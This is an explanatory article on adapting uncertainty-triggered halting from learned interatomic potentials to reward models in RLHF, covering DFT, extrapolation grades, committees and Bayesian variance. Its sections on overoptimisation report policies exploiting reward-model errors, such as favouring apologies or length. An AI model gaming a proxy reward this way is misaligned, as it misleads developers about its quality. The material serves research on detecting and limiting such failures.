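# Using uncertainty-triggered halting from molecular simulation to keep reward models within their competence

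## Learned potentials, reward models and the problem they share

Uncertainty-triggered halting is a safeguard that materials scientists build into computer simulations of moving atoms. These simulations use a learned potential, a machine-learning model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. The potential is faster than the quantum-mechanical calculation it replaces, but it is reliable only for arrangements of atoms that resemble its training data. During a run, the software estimates the uncertainty of the potential's predictions for the current arrangement. If the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, the software either stops the run or performs a new quantum-mechanical calculation and retrains the potential on the result.

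Developers of language models use a similar stand-in, a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score a language model's responses so that nobody has to read every one. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. If training goes on long enough, the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model rates highly but people do not. The case for using uncertainty-triggered halting with reward models rests on the resemblance between this problem and the one with learned potentials.

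### Simulating atoms with a learned potential

The quantum-mechanical answers usually come from density functional theory (DFT). A DFT calculation takes the positions of the atomic nuclei and computes the distribution of the electrons around them, and from that the total energy and the force on each atom. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. Simulations that run DFT at every step are usually limited to hundreds of atoms and tens of picoseconds (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), according to *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2026). A fracture simulation may need millions of atoms, and a melting or freezing simulation may need to cover microseconds.

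*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations, none on a structure of more than 350 atoms. Berkeley Lab, which led the project with Meta, reports that the calculations took six billion processor hours and that learned potentials run about 10,000 times as fast as DFT.

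*A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) defines a learned potential as a function that takes the positions and elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy. The forces generally follow as derivatives of that energy. Many designs build on the 2007 work of Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello, who wrote the total energy as a sum of per-atom contributions, each depending only on that atom's near surroundings. As a result, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, and a potential can be right about almost every atom in a simulation but badly wrong about one.

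Fitting a potential is a regression problem. *Long-range machine-learning potentials with environment-dependent charges enable predicting LO-TO splitting* (2026) gives a typical loss function, which in slightly condensed notation is:

L = Σₖ [ wₑ (Eₖ − Eₖᴰᶠᵀ)² + w_f Σᵢ |Fₖᵢ − Fₖᵢᴰᶠᵀ|² + wₛ |Sₖ − Sₖᴰᶠᵀ|² ]

Here k runs over the training configurations and i over the atoms in each. E, F and S are the predicted energies, forces and stresses, and the weights w set how much each kind of error counts. For a material with three or four elements, Jacobs and colleagues estimate that about a thousand energies and a hundred thousand force values are enough. A very good fit then differs from the DFT energy by one to ten thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

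The simulation itself, molecular dynamics, is classical mechanics. *Polarization Dynamics in Ferroelectrics* (2026) sets out the two equations behind it:

Fᵢ = −∂U/∂rᵢ  and  Fᵢ = mᵢ d²rᵢ/dt²

The first equation gives the force on atom i as the downhill slope of the potential energy U at the atom's position rᵢ. The second is Newton's law, which turns the force into an acceleration. At each step, the potential computes the forces from the current positions, and the software uses them to move every atom a very short way. The new positions are the potential's input for the next step. A step usually covers one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), so simulating one nanosecond takes between half a million and a million steps.

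The researcher chooses only the first arrangement of atoms in a run. Every later arrangement depends on the potential's earlier predictions, so a wrong force moves the atoms to the wrong positions, and the next prediction starts from there. Jacobs and colleagues hypothesize that simulations crash because the run reaches arrangements where the forces are inaccurate and change too fast for the time step, and the errors accumulate until the simulation becomes numerically unstable.

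A run can also go wrong without crashing. *Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (2025) reports simulations of small molecules in which the potential predicted too low an energy in unfamiliar regions, so the atoms moved into them. Bonds broke within tens of picoseconds at 500 kelvin, although the molecules do not have enough energy to break them at that temperature. Atoms that nearly overlap are another sign of failure. *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining* (2026) counts a whole trajectory as unphysical if any two atoms come closer than a threshold distance at any time step.

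A model interpolates when a new input lies among its training examples and extrapolates when the input lies outside them. For example, a curve fitted to measurements taken between 300 and 600 kelvin interpolates at 450 and extrapolates at 900. An atom's surroundings take many numbers to describe, so "outside" needs its own definition. One such definition uses the extrapolation grade, a number that exceeds 1 when an input lies beyond the span of the selected training data. The potential's output does not show whether it is extrapolating. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) says that potentials sometimes extrapolate "silently and catastrophically".

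Jacobs and colleagues warn that a model can fail on unusual inputs without formally extrapolating. Their example is a material that conducts lithium. A potential for it may have a tiny average error and still get the energy wrong when a lithium ion jumps between sites, because such jumps are rare and hardly affect the average. The predicted diffusion rate depends on the energies during those jumps.

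### Scoring responses with a reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which language models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and its answer was preferred.

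To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects which response a person prefers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To build the reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

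The Bradley-Terry formula allows for noise in people's choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators and drew its choices at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, the chosen response was the one the model had scored lower.

This label noise differs from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data and would shrink with more labels. Suppose a reward model gives a 50% chance that people will prefer the first of two poems. Annotators may split evenly over such pairs, in which case one more label would change little, or the training data may contain no poems of this kind, in which case one more label would help a lot. The score is the same in both cases. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward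 Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that ordinary reward models with a single output provide no uncertainty estimate, which is one reason some researchers train a committee of them and measure how much they disagree. Label noise accounts for little of a potential's uncertainty, because repeating a DFT calculation with the same settings gives practically the same energy.

Once they have a reward model, developers can train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score from the reward model in use is the proxy reward, as opposed to the gold reward, which is the score from whatever standard the reward model stands in for. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

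maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression π is the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, in which each response keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

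The penalty is there because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe how training makes the policy's responses differ from those in the preference data, so that the reward model has to score kinds of responses it was not trained on.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The conventional formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

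Learned reward models are no longer the only way to score a language model's answers during training. Where a program can check an answer, as it can for code with tests, developers can reward a passed check directly. They can also use a language model in place of human annotators. Liu and colleagues treat both methods as recent extensions of training on human feedback. Learned reward models remain in use where no such check exists. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) train them for creative writing. Their reward models are language models that output a verdict in words, which makes the distinction between a reward model and a language-model judge less clear. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues still called training on human feedback through a learned reward model the dominant way of aligning language models with what users want. Their judgement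 is about the research field and doesn't establish how much of any commercial laboratory's training works this way.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the specific numbers are dated, but later researchers have kept the set-up. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the humans with a six-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

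The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. Training past the point where a rising proxy reward still brings a rising gold reward is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gold reward R:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α controls the initial rise and β controls the eventual decline. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

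Gao and colleagues' explanation of the two constants matters for halting. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold reward would climb more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They mainly attribute the fall to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If they are right, β mostly measures the damage from extrapolation. A detector of unfamiliar responses could reduce that damage, but not the effect of the noise.

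In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have done, but it brought no measurable gain in gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. More generally, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the reward model is right about the responses the policy now favours. A small, well-targeted change in the policy can therefore exploit an error in the reward model while barely increasing the KL divergence.

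Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model on fresh labels over four rounds; overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear.

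Aouad and colleagues found that, with M comparisons, the highest gold reward a policy could reach grew as √(log M), for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. However, their theory assumes that the pairs to be compared are fixed without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Simulation researchers collect adaptively when they run DFT calculations only where the potential is uncertain, and the result does not rule out that comparisons chosen in a similar way would raise the gold reward further.

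### The correspondence

The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Role | Molecular simulation | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Costly reference | DFT | Human judgement |
| Fast stand-in | Learned potential | Reward model |
| Process that relies on it | Trajectory | Policy training |
| Typical failure | Unphysical structure | Exploited reward |

The flaw exploited in a reward model can be quite mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned in training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Best-of-N fits the third row less well than reinforcement learning does, because all its candidates come from an unchanged policy and no output feeds back into the next input.

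The mathematics is also similar. At a fixed temperature T, a long enough simulation should visit an arrangement of energy U with a probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem has the same form, with the reward in place of the negative energy and τ in place of kT (though physics fixes k, whereas a developer chooses τ). Errors therefore have the same lopsided effect in both. At 500 kelvin, kT is about 0.043 electronvolts. If a potential underestimates the energy of an arrangement by 0.2 electronvolts, that arrangement turns up about a hundred times too often compared with those the potential gets right. A response that the reward model overrates by 4.6τ gains the same factor. Errors in the other direction steer the simulation or the training away from the misjudged arrangements or responses, so they lead to missed discoveries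 or improvements and tend to go unnoticed.

Accuracy on held-out test data is therefore a poor guide to safety in either field. A test set samples errors more or less evenly, whereas a simulation concentrates on structures whose energy is underestimated, and a training run on outputs whose reward is overestimated. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) shows that a potential can have arbitrarily small average errors in energy and force and still produce an almost completely wrong distribution of simulated structures. In the small-molecule simulations where bonds broke, more training data lowered the test error but did not make the runs correspondingly more stable.

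Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap in reward modelling. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, using a separate 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories at every size tested. But with four-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

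## How a learned potential detects unfamiliar atomic arrangements

Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, trained a potential on crystalline lithium at 300 kelvin. The typical force error was 0.016 electronvolts per ångström on crystals like those in the training data, but 12.1 on liquid lithium at 900 kelvin, about 750 times as large. To stop a run before errors grow that large, the software needs a measure of how far the atomic arrangement has departed from the training data, and it must be able to compute this without a DFT calculation.

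Chepkasov and colleagues sort the available detectors into four families: disagreement within a committee of potentials, Bayesian predictive variance, the extrapolation grade, and distance or coverage in some representation of atomic structure. All of them measure how tightly the training data constrain a prediction, or how close the training data come to the new arrangement. They don't measure the error itself, which can be large even when the detectors give no warning.

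### Disagreement within a committee

The simplest detector consists of several potentials trained for the same task, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. Where training data are plentiful, all the potentials have to fit the same DFT values, so their predictions nearly coincide. Elsewhere the predictions have no such constraint and tend to diverge. Chepkasov and colleagues give three to eight potentials as typical and trace an early use of this method with neural-network potentials to Nongnuch Artrith and Jörg Behler in 2012.

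Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, measure the disagreement about the force on atom i by the member that strays furthest from the average:

dev(Fᵢ) = maxₖ |Fᵢᵏ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩|

Here k runs over the members and ⟨Fᵢ⟩ is their mean force. If five members predict forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 along one direction, the mean is 1.1 and the deviation is 0.4. Each atom gets its own value, so a single atom in unfamiliar surroundings stands out even in a large simulation.

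Per-atom energies don't offer the same advantage, because DFT supplies only the total energy, and two potentials can predict the same total while dividing it differently among the atoms. Lysogorskiy and colleagues found no correlation between disagreement in per-atom energies and the error in the total.

Disagreement about forces can also miss an unfamiliar arrangement. In a perfect crystal, the pulls on each atom from opposite sides cancel, so the force is zero by symmetry, and every member of the committee predicts zero however wrong its energies are. The predicted forces would still agree if the crystal were squeezed evenly to half its volume. Disagreement about the total energy can still reveal the problem.

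A committee of five takes about five times as much compute to train as a single model and, unless the members share some of the computation, five times as much to run. Lysogorskiy and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute, in which all members use the same description of an atom's surroundings and differ only in the coefficients they apply to it. It separated good predictions from bad ones about as well as a full committee.

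More members do not help with a shared error, a mistake that all of them make together. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, looked for such errors with committees of 100. They used about 4,300 configurations of diamond, graphite and graphene for training, and built their committees in four ways:

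- training each network on a different resample of the data
- starting each network from different random weights
- switching off random subsets of one network's nodes
- saving copies of one network at intervals late in its training

They then stretched and compressed the crystals on a computer and compared the predicted energies with DFT. With all four kinds of committee, the spread among members grew at first as the crystals left the range of the training data, but more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay outside the committee's one-standard-deviation band, and the predicted energy flattened out under stretching while the true energy rose. Committees of SchNet, a more modern type of network, were also overconfident, and in some cases their spread levelled off too.

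The cause is still unclear. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected the activation function in their networks, which flattens out for large inputs and could push all members towards the same constant output. But the final-layer outputs were stuck at the extremes of this function both far from the training data and near the equilibrium structure, which is well inside it, so the flattening cannot be the whole explanation. Switching off more nodes widened the spread, but with 80% of them off, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

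### Bayesian predictive variance

A Gaussian process gets its uncertainty from a single model. It starts from the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, with a kernel function k that puts a number on the similarity, and works out which values remain plausible once the training data are in. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, built their FLARE software on this method. FLARE compares the surroundings of two atoms through the distances within pairs and triplets of atoms. In simplified notation, the variance of a predicted force component is

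σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ

The first term is the variance before any training, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. In the second term, kₓ lists the similarities between the new surroundings x and each training example, K holds the similarities among the training examples, and σₙ is a noise level. With one training example and no noise, the formula reduces to σ² = k(x, x)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the kernel's correlation between the new surroundings and the training example. The variance is zero when the two are identical (ρ = 1) and keeps its starting value when they are unrelated (ρ = 0).

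This σ is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Despite its name, the separate noise level σₙ mostly represents error from what the model leaves out, such as atoms beyond its cutoff distance and interactions among more than three atoms. More DFT data of the same kind would not remove that error. FLARE therefore requests a DFT calculation when the epistemic uncertainty of any force component exceeds a chosen multiple of σₙ.

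σ² also cannot exceed k(x, x), however unusual the arrangement, because the second term can only reduce it. Vandermause and colleagues showed the effect with aluminium. They trained a model on one structure in which they had randomly displaced the atoms by up to 5% of the crystal's repeat distance, then tested it on displacements of 1% to 50%. The epistemic uncertainty rose above the noise level once the displacements passed 5%, as it should. Beyond 20%, it was almost at its maximum, and the true error was far larger than the estimate. At 50%, the average force was 28.6 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 0.5 in the training structure.

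The ceiling does little harm to a yes-or-no alarm, because the uncertainty stays at its maximum once it gets there. A committee's spread can fall again after rising, which is worse for this purpose. The ceiling matters more for judging how large the error is or which of two bad arrangements is worse. Retuning the kernel after each addition of data moves the ceiling, and FLARE does this automatically.

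The model needs more computation as the training set grows, because K has a row and a column for every training force. Vandermause and colleagues put the practical limit for retuning at about 1,000 training points. They stay below it by adding only the most uncertain surroundings from each DFT calculation, and they convert the finished model into lookup tables for long production runs.

*On-the-fly machine learning force field generation* (Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse, 2019) describes a related method in VASP, a widely used DFT program. The potential calculates an atom's energy as a weighted sum of the similarities between its surroundings and a chosen set of reference surroundings. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, Bayesian inference about the weights also gives an uncertainty for the energy, the forces and the stress. While building potentials to calculate the melting points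 of aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide, the software skipped more than 99% of the quantum-mechanical calculations.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues object that in Bayesian linear models of this general type, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero as the training set grows without limit, leaving only a constant noise term. A detector of this kind could therefore lose sensitivity with very large datasets. They do not test how serious this is at the dataset sizes people actually use.

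### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev's detector also uses a linear potential, but it needs no assumption about how smooth the energy is. Suppose the energy of a configuration x is a weighted sum of m fixed functions of the atomic positions:

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₘbₘ(x)

Training chooses the weights θ. The row of numbers b(x) = (b₁(x), …, bₘ(x)) is the feature vector. Now select m of the training configurations and stack their feature vectors as the rows of a square matrix A. Provided the rows are independent, they can be combined to give the feature vector of any new configuration:

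b(x) = C₁b(x⁽¹⁾) + … + Cₘb(x⁽ᵐ⁾), which means C = b(x)A⁻¹

Because the energy is linear in the features, the same coefficients apply to the energy: E(x) = C₁E(x⁽¹⁾) + … + CₘE(x⁽ᵐ⁾). The extrapolation grade γ is the largest absolute value among the coefficients. When γ is at most 1, the prediction combines the energies of the selected configurations without magnifying any of them. When one coefficient is 5, an error of 0.01 electronvolts in the corresponding training energy becomes an error of 0.05 electronvolts in the prediction.

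The grade has a second meaning, which explains how to choose the rows of A. The absolute value of the determinant of A is the volume of the box that its rows span (with two features, the area of a parallelogram). A large volume means the selected configurations differ a lot from one another and constrain the weights well.

Suppose the new configuration replaces the k-th row of A, and write b(x) as the combination above. A determinant is linear in each row, so the new determinant splits into m terms, one for each coefficient. Every term except the k-th is zero because its matrix has two identical rows, which leaves Cₖ · det A. The swap therefore multiplies the volume by |Cₖ|, and γ is the largest such factor. The MaxVol algorithm keeps swapping in training configurations that enlarge the volume until none remain. Every training configuration then has a grade of at most 1, and a configuration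 with a higher grade lies outside the range covered by the selected data.

A and b(x) depend only on atomic positions, not on energies, so the software can compute γ for an arrangement without running DFT on it. This adds little computation, because the potential already evaluates the features, and multiplying them by a stored copy of A⁻¹ takes m² multiplications for m features, or 10,000 for 100 features.

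The coefficients also connect the grade to the Bayesian approach. If the m selected energies were the only data, and each carried independent noise of size s, the noise in the prediction would be s√(C₁² + … + Cₘ²). So γ uses the largest entry of C, while the Bayesian uncertainty uses its length, and these differ by at most a factor of √m. The two measures respond differently to redundant data. Adding a thousand near-copies of a training configuration shrinks the Bayesian variance but leaves γ practically unchanged, because near-copies barely change the set that MaxVol selects.

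The derivation holds for any model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, whether or not the model describes atoms. The last layer of a typical reward model computes such a sum if developers freeze the layers beneath it.

For large simulations, it is better to compute a grade for each atom, because a sum over the whole configuration can hide one atom in bad surroundings. Podryabinkin and Shapeev compared the two approaches by using each to pick training data from 24,000 lithium configurations. They ran each resulting potential at 300 kelvin until two atoms came within 1.5 ångströms of each other, which is unphysically close. The potential trained on 100 configurations selected by the whole-configuration grade lasted 0.66 nanoseconds on average, compared with 3.84 for one trained on 92 selected by the per-atom grade and 0.18 for one trained on all 24,000. They think the per-atom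 grade probably did better because failures start locally, with two atoms too close together. At 450 kelvin, hotter than the training data, every version failed much sooner, and the per-atom one lasted 0.16 nanoseconds.

Many potentials aren't linear in their weights. The usual extension replaces each feature with the derivative of the predicted energy with respect to one weight, which treats the potential as linear for small changes around its trained state. Lysogorskiy and colleagues compared this extended grade with the simple one, which ignores the non-linearity, on a mildly non-linear potential for copper. The two grades divided the structures into familiar and unfamiliar almost identically, though the extended grade gave higher values far from the data. They preferred the simple grade because it takes much less computation. For a deep neural network with millions of weights, a matrix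 with a row and a column for each weight would be impractically large, so the method needs a smaller set of features.

### A one-dimensional example

Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate the method with a system that has a single coordinate x, between −4 and 4, and the true energy x² + x³exp(−x²/2). The potential has two features, x² and x³, so it can only approximate this. Two features call for two training points, and the pair that maximises the determinant is −4 and 4. The rows of A are then (16, −64) and (16, 64), the determinant is 2,048, and the coefficients come out as

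C₁ = x²/32 − x³/128 and C₂ = x²/32 + x³/128

Fitting the potential to the true energies at the two points gives E(x) = x² + 0.0003x³. The table compares the grade and the energies at four positions.

| x | C₁ | C₂ | γ | True energy | Fitted energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 5.08 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16.02 | 16.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 25.00 | 25.04 |
| 10 | −4.69 | 10.94 | 10.9 | 100.00 | 100.3 |

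We can check the swap rule at x = 5, where replacing (16, 64) with (25, 125) raises the determinant from 2,048 to 3,600, a factor of 1.76.

It is more common to fit the potential to a long simulation of the true system, minimising the average squared error over the positions the system visits. At kT = 1, this gives E(x) = 0.93x² + 0.21x³. Its root-mean-square error over those positions is 0.25, compared with 0.46 for the fit to the two end points, so it is the better potential by the usual standard.

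Of the two fits, this one is much worse in a simulation. Its cubic term lowers the energy on the left, so as x decreases the curve rises to a peak of about 2.7 near x = −3 and then falls without limit. The true energy there is more than 8 and still rising. At kT = 1 the system will occasionally cross a barrier of 2.7 and then slide towards minus infinity. The average error doesn't reveal this because the true system almost never visits x = −3, so errors there barely affect the average. The fit to the end points is less accurate in the middle, but its walls are in the right place and keep the system between them.

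The example also exposes a weakness of γ that Podryabinkin and Shapeev do not dwell on. At x = 2 the grade is only 0.19, yet the fitted energy is about a fifth too low. At x = 5 and x = 10 the grade indicates extrapolation, but the fit happens to be excellent because the true energy there is almost exactly x². The grade measures whether the selected data determine the weights well enough for a prediction at x, not whether a combination of x² and x³ is the right shape. A low grade is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, and it is most informative for a potential with enough features to fit the true energies closely.

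### Tests of the grade against real errors

For realistic potentials, the grade γ tracks the error. Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 lithium atoms at 300 kelvin and compared the force error with γ at each time step. For 95% of the configurations, the error lay between 0.04γ and 0.22γ electronvolts per ångström. At a grade of 2, this range is 0.08 to 0.44 electronvolts per ångström. The upper bound is five and a half times the lower, so γ gives only the order of magnitude of the error. The two constants come from one crystal at one temperature, and there is no reason to expect the same values for another material.

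Lysogorskiy and colleagues compared the grade with a committee of five potentials. They trained on part of a collection of 1,000 copper structures, all fairly close in energy to the stable crystal. They tested on the rest of that collection and on a second one ten times as large, which included structures pulled almost apart. In a separate test, they trained on aluminium-nickel alloys with at most 25% aluminium and tested on alloys with more aluminium.

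In the copper tests, no structure with a large error had a low grade or a low committee deviation, so neither detector produced a false negative. Structures classed as familiar had about the same errors as the training data. There were some false positives, where a structure was flagged even though the prediction was good. Lysogorskiy and colleagues explain these by noting that very different structures can have similar energies and forces. They recommend treating either indicator as an upper bound on the expected error.

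One of their demonstrations shows that the detectors can signal extrapolation well before the predictions become inaccurate. They pushed a single copper atom towards its neighbour in an otherwise perfect crystal. Both detectors reported extrapolation once the atoms were closer than about 2.1 ångströms, but the predicted forces stayed accurate down to about 1.5. On the larger copper collection too, errors remained moderate up to grades of around 10. A grade slightly above 1 therefore does not necessarily mean large errors, and the halting threshold has to be chosen separately.

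They chose the grade because it is equally accurate, needs one potential instead of five, and works in symmetric crystals where all forces vanish. Calculating the grade, γ, requires no DFT, so a program can also move atoms to make γ as large as possible and collect structures that the potential was not trained on. Starting from data on clusters of two and three lithium atoms, this search found four-atom clusters with grades above 1,000.

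Lysogorskiy and colleagues' clear result for committees is hard to reconcile with the shrinking spread that Kurniawan and colleagues saw in carbon. One difference is that the copper potentials were only mildly non-linear, whereas the carbon networks were almost unconstrained outside their training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues also needed the spread only to exceed a threshold, which it still does if it levels off above that threshold. Kurniawan and colleagues wanted the spread to grow with the error, and concluded that it can signal extrapolation without showing how far the extrapolation has gone.

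In molecular dynamics, the first of these may be enough. Atoms move a tiny distance per step, so a run heading toward absurd structures usually passes through mildly unfamiliar ones first, where the spread is still growing. Software that checks often enough can stop the run there. But a structure from a random search or a generative model can land directly in the far region, where a small spread is no evidence of accuracy.

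### Distance in a learned representation

The newest potentials are large networks that developers train once, on many kinds of material, and then publish for general use. Training a committee of them takes a lot of compute, and they are far from linear. But each one turns an atomic structure into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it predicts the energy. Structures that the network treats alike have similar representations, so the distance between a new structure's representation and those of the training data might measure how unfamiliar the structure is.

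In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) tested a way to estimate a potential's error on a new structure, using two published MACE potentials. Their method finds the training structures nearest to the new one, averages the distances to them, and converts that average into an expected error using a separate set of structures whose errors are known. It requires no change to the potential and adds little computation.

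Distance predicted error poorly. On test structures of the same kind as the training data, the rank correlation between distance and error was only 0.20 to 0.26, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 none. Two other detectors, which train small networks on the same internal representation, reached 0.41 to 0.64. On seven collections of molecules attached to surfaces, a much less familiar problem, the correlation for distance varied. It was negative for three collections with the smaller training set and its potential, and for one with the larger. In those cases, structures closer to the training data tended to have larger errors.

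Schmid and colleagues also used the detectors to pick out cases in which the potential led to a different final structure from DFT. Distance did about as well as guessing. They explain that the molecule had often just moved to another spot on the surface, and a molecule in the wrong spot has much the same neighbours in the representation as one in the right spot. Both arrangements were familiar, but the potential gave the wrong one the lower energy.

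Plain distance also depends on the scale of each feature, so a feature that varies a lot can outweigh one that matters more for the energy. The extrapolation grade γ doesn't have this problem. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 throughout leaves γ the same, because A⁻¹ cancels the factor. Lysogorskiy and colleagues had features whose sizes spanned eight orders of magnitude, and they suspected that this spread was why another selection method performed badly.

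More elaborate detectors make better use of the same internal representation. Chepkasov and colleagues describe PROBE, a small classifier that Mehdi, Cho and Isayev trained to output the probability that a prediction is reliable. On large held-out sets and with two kinds of potential, PROBE separated good predictions from bad ones better than committee disagreement did. Training it requires enough predictions of the relevant kind with known errors, whereas γ and plain distance need only the structures.

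Varga-Umbrich and colleagues instead compute a Bayesian variance from the derivatives of a trained network's output with respect to its weights. These derivatives are much like the features in the non-linear version of γ. When they used this variance to choose new training data for chemical reactions, the network reached a target energy error in 38% fewer rounds on average than with random choice, and a target force error in 28% fewer. In the same tests, committee disagreement had a weak and unstable correlation with the true error. But Chepkasov and colleagues also report a study of crystal defects in which disagreement among six large published potentials had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the energy error and 0.70 with the force error.

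## How a simulation halts, gets new labels and resumes

Once a detector has scored the current arrangement of atoms, the software must decide whether to rely on the potential for the next step. Podryabinkin and Shapeev build this decision into the routine that supplies the forces. At each time step, the routine receives the atomic positions and does the following:

1. It computes the extrapolation grade γ from the positions. If γ is no higher than a chosen threshold, it goes straight to step 5.
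2. It runs DFT on the arrangement.
3. It adds the result to the training set and updates the selection of configurations that defines γ.
4. It refits the potential.
5. It returns the energy, forces and stresses that the current potential predicts.

The simulation program then moves the atoms and calls the routine again. When Podryabinkin and Shapeev ran this loop on a lithium crystal at 300 kelvin, most of the DFT calculations happened in the first one to five picoseconds, and more were rarely needed after that.

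Earlier versions of the loop ran one DFT calculation every n steps, whatever the atoms were doing. Some of them discarded old results as new ones came in. A later version, by Li, Kermode and De Vita, kept all its results and cut the number of DFT calculations by a factor of 30. A fixed schedule wastes calculations on familiar arrangements and misses any unfamiliar one that appears and disappears between two checks.

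### Refitting during a run or restarting it

Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020) point out in *The MLIP package* that refitting in the middle of a run makes the total energy jump for no physical reason. An isolated system's total energy should stay constant, but a refit changes the predicted energy of the current arrangement although no atom has moved. Podryabinkin and Shapeev describe a related problem in searches for the nearest energy minimum. If a refit raises the predicted energies, the search may compare new, higher values with an old, lower one and settle on a minimum that does not exist.

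The MLIP software therefore stops the run, retrains the potential and restarts the simulation from the beginning, so any run that finishes has used a single potential throughout. Restarting is practical because the simulation takes far less computing time than the DFT calculations.

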